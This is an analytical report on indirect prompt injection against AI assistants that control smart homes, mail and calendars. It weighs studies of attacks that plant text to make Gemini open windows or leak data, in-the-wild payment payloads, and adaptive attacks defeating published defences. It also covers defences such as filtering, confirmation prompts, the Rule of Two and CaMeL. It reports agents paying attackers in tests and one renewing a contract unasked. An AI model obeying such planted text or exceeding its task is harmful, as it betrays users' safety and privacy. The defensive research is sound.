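On the device tasks, improving the prompt helped every model except GPT-5-mini, whose score did not change. Letting the models work in a loop made five of the six worse. On the faults, the six models averaged 43.4% with one attempt, 43.5% with ReAct and 42.3% with Reflexion, and each fault score in the table has a margin of error between 5 and 10 points. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that the loops did better overall on the faults and recommend agents for this work, but these figures hardly support that conclusion.

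No model reached 50% on the faults. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so the best ones available in late 2026 may do better. Still, an agent that repairs a smart home needs wide permissions. For a live trial, the team rejected Home Assistant's restricted interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks. They wrote their own tools instead, used a token that the user could revoke, blocked access to the operating system and excluded critical devices. When they asked for information from a restricted area, the agent could not get in but tried to find the information with the tools it had.

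The team's argument that these limits reduce the harm from prompt injection is reasonable but untested here. A repair agent also has to read error logs, and outsiders may be able to write some of the text in them.

### The NSA's guidance

The US National Security Agency released its guide on 20 May 2026, according to a press release from the NSA (2026). It argues that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and that safety currently depends on how carefully each developer builds a product. Its main recommendations are:

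- Use connectors that someone still maintains, review their code and, where possible, run them locally.
- Keep tools for public information, such as the weather, apart from tools that handle sensitive data.
- Check that the values in every call are within the expected range and fit the purpose.
- Run each tool with as little access as possible, and filter its outgoing connections.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
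- Treat the output of every tool as untrusted, even if the tool itself is trusted.
- Log every call, with its exact values and the identities involved.

Signing commands would not stop the email that sets the heating, because the command comes from the user's own agent. A range check would keep the temperature from reaching a dangerous level, whatever caused the command. Separation would work best, since an agent without access to the mail would never read the stranger's instruction, but the household would lose some of the convenience of using one agent for everything.

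The NSA wrote the guide for organisations, which can give these jobs to a security team. In a home, whoever connected the agent has to do them, and the other residents may not know the agent is there.

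## How likely and how serious the attacks are

Researchers have shown that planted text can make an AI assistant open a window or copy out a calendar, but these demonstrations do not measure how likely such attacks are in the homes of smart speaker owners. Nassi and colleagues tried to estimate the risk in their 2025 study of Gemini. Several security companies have since looked for attacks by people other than researchers.

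### How the Gemini study scores risk

The team adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars. They rated each attack's impact and likelihood, then used a grid to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

The team rates the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage from each attack as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, and the worst of the four ratings is the overall impact. For example, a financial loss is critical above $10,000, and a safety effect is critical if it could kill someone. For an attack that opens a window, the team rates the financial damage as negligible, the operational as minor, the safety as severe and the privacy as critical, so the overall impact is critical.

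Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A high score means that the attack is easy.

| Factor | Scores 3 | Scores 0 | Usual attack | Phishing | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A layperson | A group of data scientists | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
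| Knowledge | Public information | How the vendor built the assistant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | The user has to supply information | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The scores work out as follows:

- Usual attack: (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, or "very likely"
- Phishing: (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 0) / 6 = 2.17, or "likely"
- After mitigation: (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, or "unlikely"

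"Very likely" starts at 2.4, "likely" at 1.8, "moderately likely" at 1.2 and "unlikely" at 0.6. Phishing scores lower than the other attacks only because the victim has to type in a password or card number. The grid then gives results such as these:

| Attack | Impact | Risk before mitigation | Risk after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
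| Copying out meeting titles | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Deleting a calendar event | Minor | Medium | Very low |

### The 73% headline

According to the paper's abstract, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper lists four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14, or 71%, are rated high or above. The summary table has separate rows for streaming video through an invitation and through an email, and counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%. This is probably where the abstract's figure comes from, though this is not stated in the paper.

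Another, slightly more important error is in the summary table, which lists the safety impact of downloading a file to the victim's phone as moderate but the overall impact as minor. Under the team's own rule, the overall impact should also be moderate, which would raise the risk from medium to high and the share to 11 of 14, or 79%.

The ten threats would still rate high or above even if every attack lost four of its points for likelihood. Small changes to the scores would not alter this result, so a challenge to it should focus on what the scores measure.

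The 73% figure describes the threats on the team's list, not the proportion of users in danger, so it depends on which threats the team chose to include. Adding six minor pranks to the list would lower it to 50% without making any user safer.

### Ease is not frequency

All six factors concern how hard an attack is to carry out, not how many people want to do it. Throwing a brick through a neighbour's window would score close to the maximum, yet few people do it. A forecast of harm would need the number of people attacked and the chance that each attack succeeds, and the study estimates neither.

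Some of the information missing from the score is about the victim. An invitation can open a window only if the calendar accepts it, the user asks Gemini about their schedule, and the home has a motorised window connected to Google Home. The score accounts for the user's question, under user interaction, but not for whether the calendar accepts the invitation or the home has such a window. So opening windows and deleting calendar events both score 2.5, though far more people have a calendar than a motorised window.

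Averaging the scores can also mislead, because an attacker has to meet every requirement, and meeting one easily doesn't make up for failing another. Suppose an attack resembled the usual one but needed spyware that only a few governments can buy. Equipment would score 0, but the mean would still be 12/6 = 2.0, and the method would rate the attack "likely" for everyone.

The scores are still useful for comparing attacks and deciding what to fix first. They also support the team's main argument that companies underrated these attacks because they assumed an attacker would need rare expertise, expensive hardware or inside access. That assumption was wrong, since an attack can require just a laptop, an email address and less than a day of preparation.

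### The "unlikely" score and the attack that followed

The score of 1.17 applies to a vendor that combines five defences. The team reasoned that an attacker would need a cluster of GPUs (the processors used to run AI models), advanced AI skills, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months to get past all five.

Yair, who co-wrote the study, used his notification attack to get past Google's new defences less than two months after Google described them in its statement for the paper. SafeBreach describes trial and error and mentions no GPU cluster. Yair worked out how one safeguard probably operated by watching what Gemini accepted and refused, without access to its design. SafeBreach says the attack restored almost all the harmful outcomes that people had assumed were fixed.

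On the study's scale, a cautious score for this attack would be 3 for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for the window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge (a phone number instead of an email address), 0 for preparation and 2 for user interaction. The mean is 11/6 = 1.83, which counts as "likely". That would make opening the windows a very high risk, whereas the paper predicted a medium one.

Yair's findings don't quite refute the paper, because Google's defences differed from the five the team scored. But the abstract attributes the lower risk to "deployed mitigations", and Yair tested defences that Google had deployed.

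A small change in scoring would also have changed the prediction. The cut-off for "unlikely" is 1.2, and one more point on any factor would have given 8/6 = 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six risks that the team rated medium after mitigation, including those involving windows, video and email theft, would then all have been rated high.

Another weakness is that the method scores how hard an attack is to find, though it only has to be found once. After that, anyone who obtains the text can send it from a phone, with no special skill, until the vendor fixes the flaw. Google took about three months to confirm a fix for Yair's attack. He kept the attack private during that time, but a criminal could have sold it.

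### Planted text on the public web

Web pages are the easiest place to look for planted text, since anyone can read them. On 23 April, Google (2026) published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for phrases that often appear in prompt injections, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

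Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone. Others contained requests to add context to a summary, recommend the site's owner over competitors or stay off the site. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that most of the texts came from individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

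Google reports that the number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Because the search relied on known phrases, it would also have missed instructions with unusual wording.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten texts found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave an agent complete instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal. Others were meant to make agents delete files or obtain secret keys, while one told the assistant to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Forcepoint argued that the payment text was too specific to be a test. This is a fair inference about the author's intent, but it does not show that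 any agent paid.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither of the two companies found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Copying would also explain the repeated templates, since people who plant text on websites can read each other's pages.

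These searches provide little evidence about attacks on homes. Archives of the public web don't include invitations, emails or WhatsApp messages, and Google's search also left out most social media. Many of the people with a reason to interfere with a particular home, such as a former partner, would send the attack directly to the victim rather than put it on a web page.

### Attempts against working systems

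*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious pages that the company detected while monitoring web traffic. The group counted 22 techniques for building or hiding planted text. The clearest case, from December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions to make an AI reviewer approve it. If it had worked, the scam would have harmed shoppers rather than the owner of the AI system.

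Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which an injected prompt fooled an ad-checking system in use. It rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. A page with instructions to destroy data is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent follows them.

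The security company Zscaler came closer to measuring success. In July 2026 it reported websites containing instructions for AI agents to make small cryptocurrency payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes these sites. One was disguised as documentation for programming software and included a request for a "license fee" worth a few dollars. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the researchers linked the person behind it to ten code repositories connected with similar sites.

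Zscaler then gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool in an isolated test environment, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them (15%) paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that the text could work on real models, though many agents have no payment tool.

The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would have sent that amount, so the payments are not good evidence that the scheme worked.

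The most relevant case for office assistants is the phishing campaign that Barracuda reported in October 2026, because it sent hidden instructions to real people by email, a private channel. But the emails also contained an ordinary lure for the reader, so even a confirmed victim might have fallen for the lure rather than been harmed by the hidden instructions.

### Tools for sale and talk on criminal forums

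In late July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint called the tools experimental but "explicitly not hypothetical". Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the story for a wider audience in August, but it draws on Proofpoint's report and is not independent confirmation.

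The advertisement doesn't prove that the tool works, since criminals also defraud each other. But a working tool at that price would lower the expertise an attacker needs, which is one of the factors that the Gemini study scores.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports more recent figures from Bitsight, which monitors criminal forums. Between February and August 2026, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% on 16 forums, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Bitsight thinks police action and a move to closed channels explain part of the fall, and the 67% combines three subjects, so the figures don't show that criminals are replacing ransomware with prompt injection. Much of the talk about agents may be about using them to attack other people's systems, as one forum member did when he broke into a company's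 Notion account.

Bitsight also found forum members studying FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or add-ons for AI agents. The campaign targets people who connect agents to other systems, but it installs ordinary malware and doesn't need planted instructions.

Accounts from Proofpoint and Google suggest that attacks on AI assistants have been rare so far as much because criminals had little incentive as because defences were good. Proofpoint says criminals still rely mainly on methods that target people, because those methods work. Google says that attacks on AI systems were difficult in the past, and that the hijacked systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects both obstacles to shrink as assistants become more capable and criminals automate their work.

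### Has anyone been harmed?

People have planted instructions for AI systems in many places, and some of them were trying to steal money or data. It is much harder to show that any of this harmed someone.

| Evidence | Planted text found | Attempt to cause harm | Confirmed victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's web search | Yes, mostly pranks and experiments | A few crude ones | None reported |
| Forcepoint's ten texts | Yes | Yes, including a $5,000 payment | None named |
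| Unit 42's scam advertisement | Yes | Yes, against AI reviewers | No confirmed success |
| Zscaler's payment sites | Yes | Yes, against AI agents | No matching payments |
| Barracuda's emails | Yes | Yes, against people and their assistants | None reported |
| Proofpoint and Bitsight on forums | Not what they measured | Tools and talk only | None reported |

None of these reports identifies a victim of an attack that used planted text to reach a home device or calendar. The calendar, home and notification attacks on Gemini were researchers' demonstrations, and the companies that found EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no affected customers.

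Some cases with real losses resemble attacks on home or office assistants but are different crimes. In 2024 the agent Freysa paid out $47,000 to someone who wrote to it directly, rather than planting text for another person's assistant to read. The calendar phishing that Rapid7 described sent people malicious links without involving an assistant. Counting either case as such an attack would make the record look worse than it is.

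### Google's view and the researchers' view

In August 2025, Andy Wen of Google told WIRED that real-world cases of prompt injection were "exceedingly rare", as Engadget reports. Nassi and colleagues had just rated most of their attacks "very likely", but they were scoring how easy the attacks are rather than how often they happen, so the two statements are compatible. Their paper lists the small number of real attacks among the reasons the industry thought the risk was low.

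The main disagreement is over how reassuring a low count is. The researchers wanted their study to serve as a warning, as a 2015 demonstration did for cars when researchers remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee. They believed that, in early 2025, applications built on language models were more vulnerable to malicious prompts than to traditional attacks on a program's memory. The study does not test this bold comparison, but the more modest point that a vendor should fix an easily exploited flaw before criminals start using it does not depend on it.

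In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) agrees with David C that no complete fix is in sight, and thinks that one would take new fundamental science. If they are right, the count is unlikely to stay low, because each fix leaves other attacks to find. In that case, users are protected for now partly because few people are looking.

Google has since moved closer to this view. Gavish (2026), a member of its AI security team, writes in the post *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Three weeks later, the report on the web search predicted that attacks would grow in scale and sophistication. Wen's remark may well have been accurate in 2025, but it is too old to show how common the attacks are in late 2026.

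### What the missing records hide

Organisations use CVE entries, the numbered records in the public catalogue of security flaws, to find out which of their products need an update. When a vendor fixes an assistant on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the flaw may never get an entry. The Hacker News reports that SafeBreach lists no CVE entry for the notification attack, so a count of entries would leave it out.

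More CVE entries would improve the count of flaws, but they wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because each entry describes only a weakness. Incident databases might fill that gap if they included only confirmed harm. However, the OECD's monitor listed a working demonstration against Gemini as an incident, so its totals could overstate harm.

Weak logging, which the NSA noted in many MCP products, is a more serious problem. To recognise an injection, someone would have to find the planted text and connect it with what the assistant did, perhaps days later. Households are also much less likely than companies to investigate.

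A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each victim has a chance p of becoming a public case, independently of the others, the chance that n victims produce no public case at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If half of all victims noticed and reported the attack, there would be only a 3% chance of five victims producing no public reports, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that almost nobody had been attacked. If only one victim's case in a hundred became public, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no reports from 300 victims.

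The right value of p depends on the attack. People will notice if their shutters go up by themselves, though they may blame a faulty motor, but they probably won't notice if an attacker copies their calendar. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly reassuring about dramatic attacks on homes, but much less so about quiet theft from mail and calendars.

The researchers cannot show that their attacks happen to ordinary users, and Wen gave no figures to support his claim that they hardly ever do. Google could estimate the frequency better than anyone else, because its filters check the text that Gemini reads from mail and calendars. A regular count of the malicious invitations those filters block, with an estimate of how many they miss, would be a better measure of the risk to users than another score for how easy the attacks are.

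## Defences and what they achieve

Vendors can try to stop planted text in three ways. They can train the model and filter its input to make it less likely to follow such text. They can have the assistant ask the user before it acts. They can also prevent outsiders' text from triggering certain actions, even if the model would follow it. Google uses all three in Gemini, though its published accounts mostly describe filtering.

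### How Gemini filters what it reads

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several checks that apply when a user asks Gemini about their mail or files:

1. A classifier examines each email or file for malicious instructions. If it finds them in some items, the software removes the unsafe content and Gemini answers from the rest. If it finds them in everything, Gemini gives no answer.
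2. The software surrounds the remaining content with reminders to the model to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content.
3. Before the answer appears, the software drops images from outside sites and replaces suspicious links with a short note that it has removed them.

Google also trained the Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks, so that the model itself would be more likely to ignore planted instructions.

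The reminders are the weakest of these measures because they are just more text in the same context as the attacker's. Removing links is more dependable because ordinary software does it regardless of the model's output. But it only helps against data theft through links and images, so it would not have stopped Miggo's calendar attack or the one on the shutters.

A filter also protects only the products that have it. Google wrote in June 2025 that EchoLeak's image method did not apply to Gemini in Workspace or the Gemini app. The same month, Noma found that GeminiJack could send data out through an image address in Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product.

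Gavish explains that when someone finds a new attack, Google staff reproduce it, add it to a catalogue and generate variations on it. They use some variations to retrain the classifiers and hold others back for testing. In the meantime, a central policy engine can block a known pattern of text through a simpler, faster update. Google then runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the new defence on and off.

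Gavish reports that Google now generates these variations 75% faster, but this figure does not indicate how many attacks succeed. Neither post gives a success rate for Gemini.

The main drawback of filtering is false alarms. Suppose 10 messages in a million contain planted instructions, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10 attacks and 1,000 ordinary messages, so roughly 99 flags in 100 would be mistakes. A vendor can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but more attacks will then get through.

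According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the context, with a detection service called Prompt Shields.

### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. Both include a test built from attacks that people submitted to competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks used planted instructions meant to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment.

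| Attack set | Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% |

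Both companies' newer models did much better than their predecessors. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly because the two cards use different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both, has a rate of 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other.

The rates also hide large differences between scenarios. If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The measured figure is 20.0%, probably because the model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and is easily compromised in others.

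Results look better on OpenAI's internal test, in which its automated attacker, GPT-Red, writes the injections. The share the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so this test is closer to Astra's training than Gray Swan's test is.

Anthropic ran further tests in which the attacker could make many attempts at each scenario. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

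| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer screen | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, one in a hundred would get past both. More would get through if the attacks that get past one layer also tend to get past the other.

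Averages are especially misleading for the computer-screen test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios, but in that scenario about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded. That is a rate of 7.5%, far higher than the 0.54% average across all 14 scenarios.

Defences still improved considerably during 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 gave a breach rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts when the model was operating a computer screen without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. The equivalent figure for Opus 5 is one scenario in 14, or 7%, though Anthropic may have changed the test between the two releases.

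Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browsing scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But that result is statistically compatible with failure in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. When Anthropic published the card, it was also still setting up its bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the live model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

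None of these scenarios involves a speaker that reads a family calendar and controls the heating. Alexa+ uses some Anthropic models, but Anthropic's rates do not apply to it, because the rates for Alexa+ depend on the particular model and Amazon's safeguards.

### Why attackers who adapt do better

A fixed test checks a defence against existing attacks, and the developer may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones. A real attacker changes the wording after a failed attempt and tries again. If each new wording had a 0.2% chance of working, independently of the rest, the attacker would need about 500 attempts on average, which is not many for a program that writes them automatically.

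*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose 14 authors include some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. According to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), entrants in a 500-person competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all of them.

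The paper covers defences published by October 2025, not the safeguards described in the 2026 system cards. Its lesson about testing still applies to those safeguards, and Anthropic cites the paper when explaining why it no longer relies on fixed test sets. However, Anthropic's coding test is only partly adaptive, because the attacker learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5.

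Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than real conditions, because a real attacker does not know exactly how the victim's assistant works and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a good argument for a company's custom-built agent but a weaker one for a consumer assistant, since an attacker can open an account, buy the same speaker and practise at home. The vendor might notice the practice attempts, but the victim would receive only the version that works, with no warning.

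### Asking the user first

Confirmation prompts let the user stop an action that the model should not have proposed. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events. Gemini lists the three it has found and deletes them only after the user agrees.

How much protection user approval gives depends on what triggers the request. If ordinary software blocks every command to a smart window until the user approves it, planted text cannot remove this step by persuading the model. If the model decides when to ask, planted text may persuade it not to.

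OpenAI tested the second arrangement. It gave its models a written policy on when to stop for approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages, and set them office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
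| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, perhaps because Astra was already more careful. It helped most with payments, where it is easy to recognise when to ask. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. The tasks tested for mistakes rather than responses to planted instructions, so the table is indirect evidence about attacks.

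Every question also takes the user some time, and asking too many makes each one less effective. People gradually stop paying attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who approves ten requests a day will approve 3,650 in a year, and if one of those comes from an attacker, they may approve it out of habit. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a user who blindly confirms a warning as an example of how a sound design can fail.

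Vendors can keep confirmation requests rare by reserving them for dangerous or unexpected actions. Nassi and colleagues suggest detecting unexpected actions with software that compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user only if the results differ. When someone asks about their calendar, the assistant has no reason to open a window unless an invitation contains that instruction, so the software would ask the user first. A plain request to turn on the lights should give the same result both times, so the assistant would go ahead without asking.

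This roughly doubles the computing needed for each request. It would also raise a question whenever the user wants outside text to influence an action, as when Alexa+ copies dates from a school's email into the calendar. Models can also vary from one run to the next, as they did in *PromptShield Home*, so some differences would be meaningless.

### Why a spoken yes is weak evidence

A phone can display the action and require a tap to confirm it. A speaker without a screen has to ask aloud and then interpret what it hears, and the user may be in another room or may not hear the question over running water.

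A missed question does no harm if the assistant treats silence as a refusal. But the assistant may accept a "yes" that someone meant for something else, such as when a resident is answering a child or agreeing with a caller on the phone. Esposito and colleagues included the "yes" in their recordings, which showed that the word need not even come from a person in the room.

Consent counts only if the user noticed and understood the question. "Shall I continue?" is not enough, because a user who has just asked about their meetings will assume it means the meetings. "Open the living-room window?" is much better. The software that is about to make the tool call should word the question, because a model that has read an attacker's text may describe the action misleadingly.

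For windows, locks and payments, a vendor could require the resident to confirm each action with a tap on their phone. That would make hands-free control pointless for some of the people who need it most, including those who cannot easily use a touchscreen. A driver cannot safely look at the phone either, so the assistant should probably postpone such actions until the car has stopped.

### Countdowns, notices and undo

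Nassi and colleagues also propose a countdown with a cancel button, where the action goes ahead unless the user objects. This requires almost no effort from an attentive user, but doesn't protect someone who is asleep or out. The team recommends it only as a last resort and left it out of their estimate of the remaining risk, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

Users see security notices after a suspected attack. When Google's filters find suspicious content in a file, Gemini can withdraw its summary and show a yellow banner with a link to a help page. This alerts the user that someone may have tampered with the file. Anyone who can edit a shared document could add suspicious content to stop colleagues from summarising it, which is a nuisance but much less harmful than a leak.

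Notifying a user after an action has happened is useful if the user can reverse the action, such as turning on the lights. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a company cannot always undo the disclosure of a confidential record, even though reading the record changes nothing in the system. The guide suggests asking what is the most serious thing an agent could complete before someone else has to make a decision. For a home assistant that can send email unattended, the answer might be sending the whole family calendar to a stranger.

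### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Least privilege is an old security principle under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. If an assistant has no ability to open windows, an attacker cannot use it to open one, however the instruction is worded. This protection works even when the assistant fails to recognise the instruction as malicious.

OpenAI's guide illustrates why access to a tool is too broad a permission. In its example, a company lets an agent pay approved invoices, and the agent renews an expiring subscription to a document-signing service so it can keep working. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. The guide instead recommends granting permission for a particular task, with short-lived credentials that cover only the systems the task requires.

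A home could work the same way. When someone asks about their calendar, the assistant would get permission to read that day's events and nothing else. If it then tried to open a window, the home platform would block it, even though the household has connected its windows. Google already applies a cruder version of this to outside agents by barring them from unlocking doors. However, somebody has to decide in advance what the assistant may do for each kind of task, and an unusual request may fail or need extra approval.

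### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule gives developers a simple way to decide when an assistant has too much access. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside.

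If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta gives the example of an assistant that looks after a user's inbox. A spam message could instruct it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. There are three ways to break this chain:

| Property removed | How the email assistant changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from anyone new |
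| B | It runs without access to real private data | Most of its value for managing an inbox |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user checks the draft | Unattended replies to other people |

An assistant can also change its configuration partway through a session. It might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. It must not regain that ability during the session, because it could then send out what it had read.

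The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft, because property C also covers any change an attacker might make, such as deleting a meeting or turning on a boiler. Willison welcomed this, but soon updated his post *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of A and C as safe, and he pointed out that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without private data. Meta agreed and changed the diagram.

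The objection matters a great deal for homes. A speaker might read web pages and operate the shutters but have no access to mail, calendars or files. It has only two of the three properties and passes, unless the shutters count as a "sensitive system", in which case it has all three and fails. Treating the shutters as sensitive is safer, but the rule does not settle which household devices count as sensitive.

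Long-term memory also complicates the rule, which applies to one session at a time. If an assistant saves a stranger's text to memory, the next session begins with untrusted input in its context. A developer who starts a new session to get a clean context would have to leave the memory out or treat it as untrusted input (property A).

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and does not prevent lesser harms such as false answers. Meta also expects problems with background tasks, where there may be nobody to approve an action. Scheduled tasks in a home assistant are one example.

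### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that lets an assistant have all three properties by controlling how they interact. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years of discussion about prompt injection, called it a promising new direction.

The design divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The reading model handles untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and checks each call against a set of rules.

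The calendar attack would go differently under this design:

1. The user asks what is on the calendar today.
2. The planning model has seen only that question. It writes a program with two steps: get today's events, then display their titles and times.
3. The interpreter runs the first step. The calendar returns the events, including one whose title contains an instruction to open the window.
4. The interpreter stores each title as a value and records that it came from an invitation.
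5. The interpreter runs the second step and displays the titles. The program has no call to the window, and nothing in a title can add one.

The user sees a meeting with a strange title, and the window does not open. In Gemini's 2025 design, by contrast, the title went into the context of the orchestrator, which could call any agent.

To also block delayed tool invocation, the software must keep the displayed event titles out of the planning model's context in later turns. This makes follow-up requests such as "Move the second one to Friday" harder to handle, but the software could give the model a reference to the second event without its title.

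### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed plan does not stop every attack, because outside text can also supply the details of an action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email the notes for the next meeting to its organiser. The plan includes sending an email, but the address comes from the invitation. An attacker who wrote the invitation could receive private notes without changing the plan.

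CaMeL deals with this by attaching two labels to every value: where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines two values a and b into a new value v, the labels combine too:

sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both may read it. A summary of a stranger's email and the user's private notes therefore counts as partly from the stranger, and only people allowed to read the notes may see it. Before the assistant emails the summary, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to read it. If not, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

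The same labels could protect a heating system. If a user asks the assistant to set the temperature to whatever the landlord recommends in an email, the reading model extracts a number and the interpreter marks it as coming from the landlord. A rule might accept the landlord's number if it is between 16 and 22 degrees and require the user's confirmation otherwise. The landlord could influence the temperature, as the user intended, but couldn't turn the request into a command for the windows.

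### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

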